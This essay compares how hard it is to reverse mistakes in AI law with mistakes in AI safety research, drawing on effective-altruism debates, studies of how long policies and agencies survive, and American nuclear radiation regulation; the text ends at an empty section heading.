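# Are mistakes in AI law harder to undo than mistakes in AI safety research?

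## The claim that policy mistakes are harder to undo than research mistakes

People who want to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly go into either technical work or policy. Technical safety researchers train models, measure what the models can do, and look for ways to keep them behaving as their developers intend. People in AI policy, also called AI governance, draft, criticise and lobby for statutes, agency regulations and official standards, and sometimes for new public bodies. Donors and job-seekers compare the two fields because they have to choose between them.

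People have argued since at least 2017 that policy is a riskier field than technical research because legal instruments tend to stay in place once a government adopts them, while better research outputs replace mistaken ones. A legal instrument here means a statute, regulation, executive order, official standard or the founding act of an agency. A research output means anything technical work produces, such as a paper, measurement, training method, benchmark or model.

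The argument mixes reversibility with downside risk. Reversibility is how easily people can restore an earlier state after a decision. Downside risk is how likely a project is to leave the world worse than if nobody had done it, and how much worse. A mistake can be nearly impossible to undo but hardly matter, or do great damage in the week it takes to undo.

### Flynn's case for holding back

Carrick Flynn made an early statement of this claim in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). At the time, he managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, and did most of the institute's recruiting. He was writing for members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. He advised those drawn to AI policy to build skills and take positions of influence,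 but to hold off on concrete proposals.

Flynn started from the view that nobody could yet say whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, or whether a government should set up a national AI laboratory or impose strict liability for AI accidents. In an endnote, he reported hearing at least minimally plausible arguments that openness, antitrust law and government regulation might be bad, and that invasive surveillance and more concentrated corporate power might be good. He found these arguments counter-intuitive and stressed that nobody held the positions firmly. Still, if such arguments had any force, a well-meaning advocate could not even be sure whether a policy would help or harm.

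Flynn also argued that policies can be hard to reverse. Path dependence, where an early choice makes later changes harder, develops quickly in many areas of policy. After someone has lobbied successfully for a law, it is difficult to get the exact opposite passed soon afterwards. He wrote, "It is much easier to start an arms race than to stop it." He therefore wanted people to wait until the strategic picture was clear, with three exceptions he considered robust: governments should fund safety research, commit to a principle of the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added a fourth, that they should fund joint intergovernmental research projects in fairly neutral countries. The list drew objections before he published it. Flynn quotes Miles Brundage, who pointed out that governments could try to avoid an arms race in many ways and that nobody knew which was best.

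Flynn's remark about laws is narrower than the claim people use it to support. Passing the exact opposite of a recent law is about the hardest correction a legislature can attempt. The legislature can also amend the law, postpone the date on which duties begin, cut the enforcement budget, or repeal the law and return to having no rule. Flynn did not assess how hard any of these would be.

Not all of his readers accepted the ranking either. One commenter, klevanoff, agreed with most of the post but replied that policy paths also become harder to change while careful people wait, because less careful people get their own policies adopted. Another compared trying to foresee every pitfall of a policy with trying to do the same for an AI design, and thought policy was more forgiving because people would more likely get a chance to correct it, although correction could still prove very hard or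 even impossible. The post is now labeled "No longer endorsed", so it is poor evidence of what Flynn thinks today, though it is still good evidence of what people in the field thought in 2017.

The claim stayed in use after he stopped endorsing it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and an early proponent of regulating the training of large models, restated it in June 2024 in a retrospective on the language model GPT-2. "Policy is a ratchet and things tend to accrete over time", he wrote, in a passage that Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog. Clark argued that the more a proposal focuses on risk, the more power it tends to give some public authority, and that governments do not like to give power back, so the powers they receive today are the least they will have tomorrow. The forum post *GPT2 five years on* has a longer extract, in which Clark gives advice close to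 Flynn's. He recommends advocating a couple of ideas that look good in all futures and not betting on rules made to fit one particular forecast.

Flynn called reversal difficult, while Clark guaranteed that it would not happen. Clark also appealed to history, so his claim can be tested against data on how long laws and agencies survive. But his claim concerns authority. A regulator that keeps all its powers can still withdraw a bad rule, so even if Clark is right about power, mistakes in using it may be correctable.

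### What the grantmakers said in 2022

While Flynn and Clark were giving advice, the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism, had to decide which applications to fund. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and funded 263, for about $9.1 million, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, a retrospective by the fund's chair.

In August 2022, a past grantee complained publicly that the Long Term Future Fund invited policy applications but hardly ever funded them. *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* (weeatquince, 2022) listed several competent-looking applicants whom the fund had turned down. It also paraphrased feedback that applicants had reported. Some had heard that start-up policy projects were too risky, and others had heard the concern that a project might succeed and then be hard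 to shut down if the fund changed its mind.

Oliver Habryka, one of two fund managers who answered at length, described himself as probably the most sceptical of policy work among the fund's managers. He said that he often put the same hard questions to people in alignment research, the technical work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, but framed them more optimistically. He thought it more likely that at least some alignment research would work. He also thought that marginal bad alignment research carried less downside risk than marginal policy advocacy, where "marginal" means the next project a donor might fund rather than the field as a whole.

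Habryka's comparison states the claim directly, but he gave no argument for it. Elsewhere in the thread he gave other reasons for his scepticism, none of which concern how hard it is to repeal a law. He had seen attempts to place capable people in government fail a good number of times, and he thought that kind of generic power-seeking was somewhat uncooperative and bad for the community's thinking.

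Asya Bergal, who headed the fund, explained its practice in more detail. She separated research on policy from projects that interact with policymakers. The fund regularly paid for policy research, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and individual doctoral students. For projects that involve contact with policymakers her bar was much higher, and she could think of three such grants in the previous year. She saw four ways in which those projects could do harm:

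1. They could push policies that are harmful.
2. They could make key issues partisan.
3. They could leave policymakers or the wider public with the impression that people who care about the long-term future are off-putting, unrealistic or incompetent.
4. They could take up the space, so that later advocates with similar requests feel that they have to work through the existing project.

Only the promotion of harmful policies concerns laws themselves. Partisanship, bad impressions and crowding harm relationships and reputations. A project can cause all three without changing any statute, and repealing a law would not undo them. Technical researchers can cause them too. For example, a laboratory whose alarming results are later discredited also makes its allies look incompetent.

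Bergal did argue from reversibility, but about organisations. The fund set a higher bar for them than for other projects because an organisation is likely to continue even after the fund decides it no longer deserves money. This reasoning applies equally to technical research groups and think tanks.

Ian David Moss, who knew the processes of at least three grantmakers in the movement, replied that such funders overrate the accidental harm that policy projects do. He mainly argued that the policy process in Western democracies protects against bad ideas for the same reason that it often waters down good ones. Lobbyists, donors, journalists, think tanks, agency staff and politicians all try to influence a proposal, and getting one adopted is almost impossible without support from a diverse range of them.

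Moss used a recent case to answer the worry about partisanship. Flynn, who had advised caution in 2017, had just run for Congress in a Democratic primary with the backing of two of the party's largest donors. Moss argued that if funders were right to worry about partisanship, the campaign should have been among the riskiest things the community had ever taken on, but he thought it had hardly politicised concern for the long-term future. As for bad impressions, he expected an incompetent advocate to make little progress and so do little damage. He also doubted that one more organisation would take up much of a policymaker's attention, since many already compete for it.

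Bergal conceded that harmful policies and partisanship were very unlikely results of most grants, and noted that both go together with unusual success at getting things implemented. She disagreed about impressions, writing that people who seek a policymaker's attention often get it, and that the policymaker forms a view of them whether or not the proposal advances. She had seen crowding happen in other projects in the movement, though she accepted that it was not unique to policy. She disagreed with Moss mainly about the upside of the projects the fund had rejected, which seemed limited to her because their policy requests did not seem all that good.

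By the end of the exchange, the person with the most influence on the fund's practice was defending the higher bar mainly on the grounds of small expected benefits and social side effects, and hardly relied on the permanence of statutes. The thread is decent evidence that funders treated policy as riskier, but weak evidence that policy is riskier because laws last. It consists of opinions that a few people in one small community posted in a comment section, and none of them cited a bad AI law that had proved impossible to remove.

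Moss's argument also applies to repeal, which he did not discuss. The interests that can stop a bad bill can also stop the repeal of a bad law, and by then they include whoever has gained from the law. A political system with many ways to block a change should produce fewer mistakes but keep each one longer. Whether policy mistakes then do more or less harm than research mistakes depends on how many of each there are and how long they last.

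### Pricing the way back

For a definition of reversibility that can take numbers, the best starting point is Schubert and Garfinkel (2017), in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*. They were concerned with the strategy of the effective altruism movement, for instance whether it should ally itself with a political party, but the definition is general. Suppose a decision moves the world from state A to state B. Then

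reversibility = 1 / (direct cost of returning to A).

Reversibility is one divided by the direct cost of returning to the earlier state, so it is one half if the return costs 2 units and one two-hundredth if it costs 200. If nobody can return, the cost is infinite and reversibility is zero. The direct cost covers the switch itself but not the opportunity cost of giving up the current state. Schubert and Garfinkel illustrate this with a national park that somebody has built on. The direct cost of restoring it includes demolishing the buildings, replanting the trees and bringing in animals, but not the tax revenue lost when businesses have to leave.

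They value reversibility because of option value, the expected value of keeping a choice available until more is known. A white cloth can be dyed black at any time, but making it white again takes far more work, so dyeing it gives up a choice. They add that reversibility is worth nothing to someone who is already certain how good the options are or who has no way of learning more. The argument about AI policy therefore depends on people being unsure now and expecting to know more later.

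Schubert and Garfinkel also connect hard-to-reverse decisions with what Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse. When any one member of a group can act for all, the chance that somebody acts grows with the size of the group, whether or not the act is wise. Schubert and Garfinkel note that many hard-to-reverse decisions escape the curse because nobody can take them alone. A statute is one of these, since it needs a majority. But a paper needs only its authors' agreement, and a single company can put a model on the internet, so neither has to pass a filter like the one Moss described.

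In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, Michael Aird, writing as MichaelA (2023), distinguished two ways an action's effects can be undone: they may fade after the action stops, or someone may deliberately reverse them. His example is a campaign to bring an issue to politicians' attention. The campaigners think it is probably a good idea, but later conclude that it was bad and stop. Other business might then push the issue down the agenda. Or the issue might stay prominent but would have become prominent anyway, in which case the campaign's own contribution shrinks with time. The campaigners could also go back to the people they had persuaded and explain their change of mind. Aird expected fading to generally matter more than active reversal, because the ways he could think of to actively reverse an effect were difficult or involved something like misleading people.

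This helps with the harms on Bergal's list, because attention and impressions tend to fade as staff move on and newer advocates arrive. Aird's expectation fits statutes poorly, since a neglected statute stays in force until somebody ends it. The exception is a statute with a sunset clause, which expires on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Neglected papers also stay in the library, but their influence depends on people continuing to use them.

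In economics, Verbruggen's *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (2013) similarly distinguishes revoking an action from reversing its effects. He measures revocability by the costs of revoking the action, which change over time. To assess reversibility, he also considers how long the impacts last and whether anything can substitute for what people have lost. He too treats reversibility as a scale, running from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility at the far end.

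### The text, the practice and the harm

Schubert and Garfinkel's definition doesn't specify how to describe state A, and whether mistakes in law are harder to undo than mistakes in research depends heavily on that description. One vote can restore A if it means the statute book as it was, but no vote can if it means the industry as it was. A decision leaves behind at least three things that somebody might want to undo.

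The most visible part of a mistake is the text or file: the statute, the paper, or the file that holds a model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which are enough to run the model). A legislature can repeal a statute, and a journal can retract a paper. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but if it has let others download the weights, it can delete its own copy but not theirs.

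People also build practices around a law. Firms hire compliance staff and rewrite contracts to satisfy it, the regulator trains inspectors, and courts decide cases under it. Much of this can survive repeal for a while, out of habit or because dismantling it would cost money. Similarly, other research groups adopt a method, or a company routinely runs a benchmark before each release, and people who never see a retraction notice carry on as before. A practice can also end before the law does, as when officials stop enforcing a statute that nobody has repealed.

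The last issue is the harm done before a mistake is corrected. A start-up may have closed because it could not afford the paperwork, or a laboratory may have had an accident after skipping a safety test that a mistaken paper had reported was pointless. Restoring the old text does not reopen the start-up or undo the accident. Money can make up for some losses, but others have no substitute, and in those cases Verbruggen's third variable is decisive.

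Comparisons between policy and research often contrast the practice around a law, including its agencies and vested interests, with the text of a paper, which an author can correct in an afternoon. A fair comparison would compare texts with texts and practices with practices. It should also consider who can undo the mistake. A legislature or court can end a legal duty for everyone in the jurisdiction, though getting it to act may take years. No comparable body can end a research practice spread across hundreds of laboratories or withdraw files that people have already downloaded.

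### A worked example

Some arithmetic makes it easier to see what the disagreement depends on. The formula is deliberately simplified and comes from none of the sources above, and all its numbers are invented.

Expected harm = h × (d + 1/(r + f)) + s

Here h is the harm a mistake does each year while it operates, and d is the number of years before anyone notices it. After that, the harm can end in two ways, which correspond to Aird's distinction: people correct the mistake, at a yearly rate r, or it fades unaided, at a yearly rate f. If both rates stay constant, the mistake lasts another 1/(r + f) years on average. The last term, s, is harm that no later action can remove. The formula assumes that nothing fades before anyone notices the mistake, weights future and present harm equally, and measures very different kinds of harm in one unit.

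| Mistake | h | d | r | f | s | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law | 10 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 | 125 |
| A paper | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| Released model weights | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | s | 25 + s |

The law's two rates add up to 0.1, so it stays in effect for ten years on average after people recognise the mistake. Including the two years before that, it does 10 units of harm a year for twelve years, or 120 units, and 5 units of permanent harm bring the total to 125. The paper does 1 unit of harm a year for two years before people discover the mistake and two years after, or 4 units, and 1 unit of permanent harm brings the total to 5.

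On these figures the law does twenty-five times as much harm as the paper, which fits the usual claim, but slow correction is only part of the reason. If the law had the paper's rates of correction and fading, its total would drop from 125 to 45, still nine times the paper's. If the paper had the law's rates, its total would rise only from 5 to 13. Lasting longer adds more harm when the yearly harm is larger, and the example assumed that a bad law does ten times as much harm each year. People who say that policy mistakes are worse because they last longer are usually also assuming that they do more harm each year.

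The table also shows only the harm from mistakes that have already happened. Moss argued that most bad proposals never become law. If one in fifty does, a bad proposal has an expected harm of 125/50, or 2.5, which is half the harm of a bad paper that is certain to be published. The expected harms are equal if one in twenty-five proposals becomes law. A funder comparing projects needs to know the probability that a proposal becomes law at least as much as an estimate of how long statutes survive.

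Released weights differ from both because nobody can recall the copies, so the rate of correction is zero. The example assumes that people notice the problem within six months and that the harm fades fairly fast, at a rate of 0.5 a year, as users move to newer models. The temporary harm is therefore 10 × (0.5 + 2), or 25, a fifth of the law's total. If the release does no permanent harm, the law is a much worse mistake, even though a legislature can repeal it.

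The weights become worse than the law when s passes 100. A small chance of very large harm could raise s that far, since a 1 percent chance that somebody uses the model to do 10,000 units of permanent harm adds exactly 100. At half a percent the law is still worse, and at 2 percent the weights are worse by a wide margin. If a bad statute does 50 units of permanent harm instead of 5, the threshold for s rises to 145. Faster repeal or quicker replacement of old models reduces the term 1/(r + f) but does not change s.

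## How long laws and agencies last

The worked example assumed that people correct a bad law at a rate of 5 percent a year and that its effects fade at the same rate. Economists and political scientists have collected data that can roughly replace those invented numbers, although they studied laws in general, not just mistaken ones.

Zach Freitas-Groff, then an economist at Stanford, studied more than 800 policies that voters in American states had decided in close referendums since 1900, and recorded whether each was in operation decades later. He estimates that passing a referendum raises the chance that the policy is operating 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. This estimate appears in the abstract of his paper, reprinted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Persistence in policy* (2023). He also explained the results to effective altruists in *How Long Do Policy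 Changes Matter?* (2023).

### Comparing narrow wins with narrow defeats

Counting the laws that survive would not show how much difference it made to pass them, because voters tend to pass popular measures and then keep them, and might have adopted the same measures a few years later anyway. Freitas-Groff addressed this with a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. He studied referendums that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, which is typically 50 percent. A measure that wins 50.5 percent of the vote is hardly more popular than one that wins 49.5 percent, and bad weather on polling day could have reversed the results, but only the first becomes law. If the two groups still differ decades later, passage is the most likely reason.

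Effect after t years = share of barely passed measures in operation after t years − share of barely failed measures in operation after t years

A measure with 52 percent support differs a little from one with 48 percent, so researchers fit a line or curve to the results on each side of the threshold and estimate the gap between the two at the threshold. The method also requires that nobody can steer measures to one side of the threshold, which would be difficult to do in a statewide vote.

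After 100 years, just under 80 percent of the measures that barely passed were in place, compared with just under 40 percent of those that barely failed. Many of the failed measures passed within a few years or decades of their defeat, and then the gap between the two groups levelled off.

The first of these figures alone overstates how much passage mattered. If the barely failed measures show what would have happened to the ones that passed, about half of the laws that survived the century would have been in force even if they had failed that vote. The 40-point gap is therefore the better number for someone worried about helping to pass a bad law, since it estimates how often a law is still in force because of that vote.

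Narrow rejections also tended to last. More than 60 percent of the measures that barely failed were not in operation a century later, so voters who narrowly turned down a good idea usually went without it. The gap between measures that barely passed and those that barely failed therefore reflects how long both mistaken approvals and mistaken rejections last. A legislature that narrowly rejects a useful AI safety law may not return to it for decades, and people who call policy risky because laws persist seldom consider that risk.

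Sponsors do not always learn much from losing, either. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) studied municipalities that held referendums on preserving land. When a first referendum failed and the municipality tried again, they found no systematic pattern in how the proposals changed, although voters seemed to respond well to changes.

Grantmakers usually decide whether to fund a campaign, not how to vote on a measure already on the ballot. Freitas-Groff estimates that successfully proposing a policy has an effect about 50 percent larger than passing one already proposed, because without the campaign there might have been no vote at all. This figure assumes that passing a measure has the same effect on the first attempt as on any later one, which he called a fairly strong assumption. If he is right, the Long Term Future Fund had more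 reason than the main estimate suggests to care whether the policies it might support were good, and it gave up more when it turned down a good one.

### Why nobody comes back to them

Freitas-Groff found that neither a policy's impact, which he scored on a five-point scale, nor its officially projected cost to the state predicted how long the effect lasted. This is evidence against the explanation that the surviving laws are too trivial for anyone to bother repealing. When he excluded policies that had arguably become obsolete, the estimated effect grew, because states often repeal such policies.

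Besides state referendums, he studied acts of Congress, state legislation and referendums in other countries. The samples for Congress and other countries were much smaller and ended earlier, but the pattern was similar. In Congress, however, bills that failed often passed later in a weaker form, and he found something similar for taxes. The first vote seems to have less lasting effect where politicians can bargain over the strength of a measure.

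Fading attention is the explanation that fits his data best. A proposal tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then falls back towards normal, and neither the opponents of a law that passed nor the supporters of one that failed find another campaign worthwhile. He found no evidence that people change their minds once a policy is in place, or that having a policy in place builds support for it over time.

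Most of the persistence in these data seems to come from people no longer thinking about the law, though Flynn's path dependence and Clark's ratchet may both be real. A law that nobody has tried to repeal might be easy to repeal, so a long life is weak evidence that a law is hard to undo. People living under a bad law may not care whether it lasts because it was forgotten or because it is hard to repeal, since it harms them either way. But a legislature that has only forgotten a law can be made to reconsider it, for instance by a sunset clause, which would do less against an interest group determined to keep the law.

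Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of a policy at about 50 years. If the decline were steady, the rate would be about 0.014 a year, compared with the 0.1 used in the worked example for correction and fading together. With the lower rate in the example's formula, the bad law would last about 72 years after people recognised the mistake, and its expected harm would rise from 125 units to about 746.

This is probably too gloomy for a mistake that people have recognised. The sample mixes good laws with bad ones, and there was no reason to repeal most of the good ones. A lack of attention also seems to keep laws in place, and a recognised mistake already has people's attention. Fading attention does more to lengthen d, the time before anyone notices that a law is doing harm. The actual decline slowed after the first few decades, so Freitas-Groff thinks that passing a policy adds at least 100 years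 on average to the time it is in place. He says effective altruist organisations typically assume about five years.

### What this predicts for AI laws

Laws that pass easily should show a smaller effect than laws that barely pass, because a popular measure would probably have passed eventually. Freitas-Groff ran a simulation and found that persistence at 100 years was about 25 percent smaller for measures with more than 55 percent support. That reduction would shrink a 40-point gap to about 30 points.

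Policies also persisted less if they directly affected many people or had more news coverage before the election cycle. AI laws should rank near the top on both measures, since newspapers cover them closely, large companies lobby over them, and the products they regulate have hundreds of millions of users. If so, opponents will probably keep trying to undo AI laws that pass, and supporters will keep reviving AI bills that fail. Colorado repealed its AI law before it had fully applied, which fits this prediction well, but one state is weak evidence.

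Freitas-Groff describes the influence of attention on persistence as real but not hugely dramatic, so an AI law that persists somewhat less than average could still last for decades. Attention also goes to a law's best-known provisions. Few voters will have a view on how a law defines a "developer" or which form a company must use to report an accident. If fading attention causes persistence, mistakes in provisions like these should last longest.

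AI changes faster than most things that states regulate, so a legislature may repeal a rule once the technology has made it pointless. Or the rule may stay on the books but stop mattering, for example because no company still builds the kind of system it covers. Freitas-Groff suggested that the impact of a policy may depend more on whether technology makes it obsolete than on politics. He had too few observations on any single subject to say whether one area of policy differs from the rest, and no AI law is old enough to be in the older part of his data.

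His study also cannot be used to rank law against research, because he offered no estimate for how long scientific findings last. He considered whether the results favoured policy over other kinds of social change, but had no comparable estimates for corporate policies or culture. His best guess, with a lot of uncertainty, was that both persist less than laws.

### Counting dead agencies

Clark's remark about a ratchet concerned public authority, much of which sits in agencies. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman tested the common opinion that government agencies hardly ever die. He found that only 27 of the American federal agencies that existed in 1923 had died by 1973. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), Lewis counted 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 of them had ended by the close of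 1997.

Lewis divides Kaufman's 27 deaths by a total of 421 agencies and gets 6 percent. Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues report in *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?* that 15 percent of the agencies alive in 1923 had disappeared by 1973. Both can be right, because the 421 include agencies founded after 1923, and 27 deaths at 15 percent imply a starting group of about 180. The 15 percent figure is the better measure of survival over fifty years. Lewis gives his own result as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent, which is the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article.

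| | Kaufman | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies counted | Those in existence in 1923 or 1973, in executive departments only | Those created from 1946 to 1997, including independent agencies |
| What counts as an end | The boundaries around the group disappear | Abolition with all functions, or a change of name, location and function together |
| Ended | 27, or about 15 percent of those alive in 1923 | 251 of 426, or 59 percent |

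Much of the difference comes from which agencies each study counted. Kaufman compared two snapshots taken fifty years apart, so he missed agencies that were both created and abolished between them, such as one founded in 1933 and abolished in 1943. He also left out independent agencies, which may be less durable than those inside cabinet departments. Lewis followed every agency in his sample from its creation, so he included the short-lived ones. His sample may understate how long agencies last, because it leaves out those founded before 1933, which were more likely to rest on a statute, and statutory agencies last longer.

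How an agency's ending is defined explains more of the gap. Lewis does not count an agency as ended if it has only changed its name or moved whole into a larger one. The American AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed in 2025, would therefore not count as ended because of its new name alone. But he does count an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all change, even if its staff and some of its work carry on elsewhere. Kuipers and colleagues point out that this may have biased his death rate upwards, and that Kaufman's selection may have been somewhat conservative.

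"Terminated" can describe quite different outcomes, as the agencies that Congress closed in 1995 show. The Bureau of Mines lost its staff and most of its functions. The National Biological Service lost its independence, but most of its people and work moved to the United States Geological Survey. Congress also abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission but created a Surface Transportation Board to do its remaining work. Of these closures, only that of the Bureau of Mines comes close to a full reversal for someone who thinks the government should never have regulated the subject.

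Lewis accepts much of the idea that government never shrinks, although his numbers are often read as refuting it. He agrees that the federal government rarely gives up the authority to carry out an activity once a law has granted it, and that when an agency is abolished, other agencies usually take over its functions. Clark wrote something similar. But Lewis argues that reorganisation still matters, because an agency's position and the number of political appointees inside it affect what policies it carries out. So a government can replace a bad AI regulator, and may do so fairly often, without giving up the power to regulate AI.

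Lewis also estimated what affects an agency's hazard rate, which is the probability that it ends in a given period if it has survived until then. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. The hazard rose by about 67 percent when the president was from a different party than the president at the agency's founding, and it roughly doubled when one party held both Congress and the presidency. Agencies founded when one party controlled the whole government were about 20 percent less likely to survive ten years if the other party later controlled all of it. Wars also raised the hazard, because presidents reorganize the government to fight them.

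In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) argued that an agency's risk of being abolished should not simply decline from the day it is founded, as people used to assume it did, because politicians end agencies only after learning how they perform. Their data on federal agencies from 1946 to 1997 supported this. A new AI agency might therefore face little risk in its first few years and more later, so surviving those early years would be weak evidence that it will last.

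### Changing a programme without ending it

Statutes also set up spending programmes. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003 and found high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Changes came faster when control of Congress passed from one party to the other, and eliminations jumped in Ronald Reagan's first year as president. *Matters of Life and Death* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2007), an earlier version of the work, reported that programmes end sooner when the coalition behind them loses seats and last longer when it gains them.

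Eric Patashnik, who studies what happens to reforms after they pass, discussed this research in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. He said that a programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance of changing substantially or ending in each of its first ten years. If that rate were constant, between a third and two fifths of programmes would change substantially or end within the decade.

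That figure is close to the 5 percent a year assumed in the worked example for correcting a bad law, but it comes from programmes that need money. Congress has to vote funds for discretionary programmes every year, so somebody regularly has a reason to look at them. A law that requires AI companies to publish safety plans stays in force without such a vote, so laws like it may well change less often.

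Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, argued that whether a significant act of Congress keeps its original form or changes soon after passage depends partly on the politics at the time it was enacted, in particular whether the two parties shared control of the government and how far the House and Senate disagreed. Advocates can observe both conditions before the vote, which gives them some basis for judging how stable a law would be.

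Programmes can change often even if policies last as long as Freitas-Groff found, because he counted a policy as present if some version of it was in place. Berry and his colleagues counted restructuring as a change even when the programme continued. A law can therefore be amended several times and still count as surviving. An amendment can correct a badly drafted definition or an excessive reporting duty and leave the rest of the law in place. But amendments may never undo a mistaken decision to regulate the activity at all, and the record gives much less reason to expect that correction.

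## American nuclear regulation: a scientific assumption written into law

People who warn against regulating AI early often cite American nuclear power, but the history supports only some of their account. They say that officials in the 1950s wrote an unproven assumption about radiation into law, that the assumption made reactors unaffordable, and that nobody has managed to remove it. That would be a textbook case of what Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, call "locking in poorly designed rules". However, radiation scientists still dispute whether the assumption was wrong, and the high cost of reactors had several causes.

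### Risk in proportion to dose

Ionising radiation damages DNA and can cause cancer. The evidence is strong at high doses, much of it from survivors of the atomic bombs, and weak at the low doses that nuclear workers and people living near reactors receive. Regulators fill the gap with the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that the added risk of cancer is proportional to dose all the way down to zero:

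Added risk = k × dose

Here k is the risk per unit of dose, which researchers estimate mainly from people who received large doses. Half the dose carries half the risk, and even the smallest dose carries some.

The American limits are 5 rem a year for a worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public. A rem is a unit of radiation dose weighted for biological harm. Suppose k is 0.05 percentage points per rem, a round number close to what radiation protection bodies use for fatal cancer. A dose of 0.1 rem then adds a risk of 1 in 20,000. That risk is small for one person, but if a million people receive the dose, the model predicts 50 deaths.

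Nobody could find those deaths by counting. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors and radioactive materials. With the same k, a dose of 1 rem raises that share from 20 to 20.05 percent. A study would need about 5 million exposed people and 5 million unexposed people for that difference to equal even two standard errors. At 0.1 rem it would need more than 500 million in each group, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the dose.

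If every dose carries some risk, so do doses below the limit. Operators must therefore also keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which means trying to reduce doses even when they are already well under the limit, as Pappas explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (2026). A government can drop ALARA without changing the model or the dose limits, or change the limits and keep ALARA.

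### From committee advice to binding rules

In 1956 a genetics panel of the US National Academy of Sciences advised treating radiation's harm to genes as proportional to dose, and other expert committees later applied the same reasoning to cancer. An independent body of specialists, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), became especially influential, although its recommendations are not binding. In 1959 it advised keeping doses "as low as practicable", the forerunner of "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA).

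The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, turned advice of this kind into American law. When it issued radiation standards in 1957, it said they could change with new scientific knowledge or further experience.

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, largely because critics no longer trusted it to both promote and regulate nuclear power. The NRC took over regulation in January 1975, and the same act kept the AEC's existing rules in force until someone changed them. This fits Lewis's observation that other agencies usually take over the functions of an abolished one. Anyone counting abolished agencies would record this as a reversal, but little had changed for reactor operators except the name of their regulator.

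The NRC last made a major revision of its radiation standards in 1991, when it largely adopted recommendations that the ICRP had published in 1977. It acknowledged then that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer, or whether any such risk is proportional to dose. It chose LNT as a matter of policy because there was no convincing evidence of a threshold, and it preferred to risk overestimating the danger rather than underestimating it.

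### Two failed attempts to change the rules

The ICRP revised its advice around 1990 and again in 2007. In 2002, NRC staff began trying to bring the American rules into line with what became the 2007 recommendations. Ten years later the commissioners approved part of this work but refused to develop a lower limit for workers. When the staff asked for public comments in 2014, they received 90 individual comments and about 3,000 form letters. Most opposed the revision, largely because the writers doubted that its safety benefits justified the cost of switching. The NRC dropped the project in December 2016, after more than fourteen years.

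Critics of LNT, meanwhile, wanted looser rules. In February 2015 they filed three petitions asking the NRC to abandon the model, remove ALARA, double the workers' limit to 10 rem and apply the same limit to the public. They argued that low doses of radiation are good for people, an idea called hormesis. The NRC did not deny the petitions until August 2021, saying that no authoritative scientific advisory body supported hormesis as a basis for regulation.

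The usual account mentions only the second failure. But the difficulty of changing the rules has protected the industry as well as burdened it. The ICRP recommended cutting the dose limit for workers from 5 rem a year to an average of 2, and the American limit is still 5. An environmental campaigner could cite this case as a dangerously lax rule that nobody can tighten, about as fairly as a reactor company could cite it as an overly strict rule that nobody can loosen.

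### What holds a rule in place

ALARA would remain elsewhere if the NRC deleted it from the federal regulations. It may also appear in licence conditions, technical specifications, purchasing requirements, contracts and state law, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). Many states regulate radioactive materials themselves under agreements with the NRC and may have to rewrite their rules to match. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty the United States has joined, also includes the principle. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group, sees the NRC's reconsideration as a legitimate chance to modernise, but its *Why Modernization of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Radiation Protection Framework Requires Coordination* argues that the agency must consider other federal law to do it well.

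Courts further slow changes to rules. In 1983, in a case about car safety, the Supreme Court held that an agency needs a reasoned explanation to rescind a rule, just as it does to make one. The NRC had spent six years reviewing LNT before it upheld the model in 2021, so dropping it soon afterwards would have been hard to explain. *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), written by lawyers and published on Mondaq, argues that the agency's latest proposal is more likely to survive a legal challenge because it keeps the model, given how little new evidence has appeared since that review.

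Liability has given operators a reason to prefer the existing dose limits. In lawsuits over the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a federal appeals court held in 1995 that the limits, not ALARA, set the standard of care. A company that can show it stayed within them has a defence, which new limits could weaken.

Nuclear sites have also spent decades training staff and writing procedures to reduce doses, and the NRC now believes that this practice became stricter than the rule. In 2021 it defended ALARA by explaining that the rule requires only reasonable measures, and it still describes the requirement that way. But it says operators came to feel that they should use any available means of reducing a dose, partly because they feared enforcement. It also says that companies generally set a much higher price on avoiding a given dose than its own guidance does. If the NRC is right, habit and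 caution created much of the burden without any change to the rule's text, and amending the text may not be enough to remove it.

### How much of the cost came from safety rules

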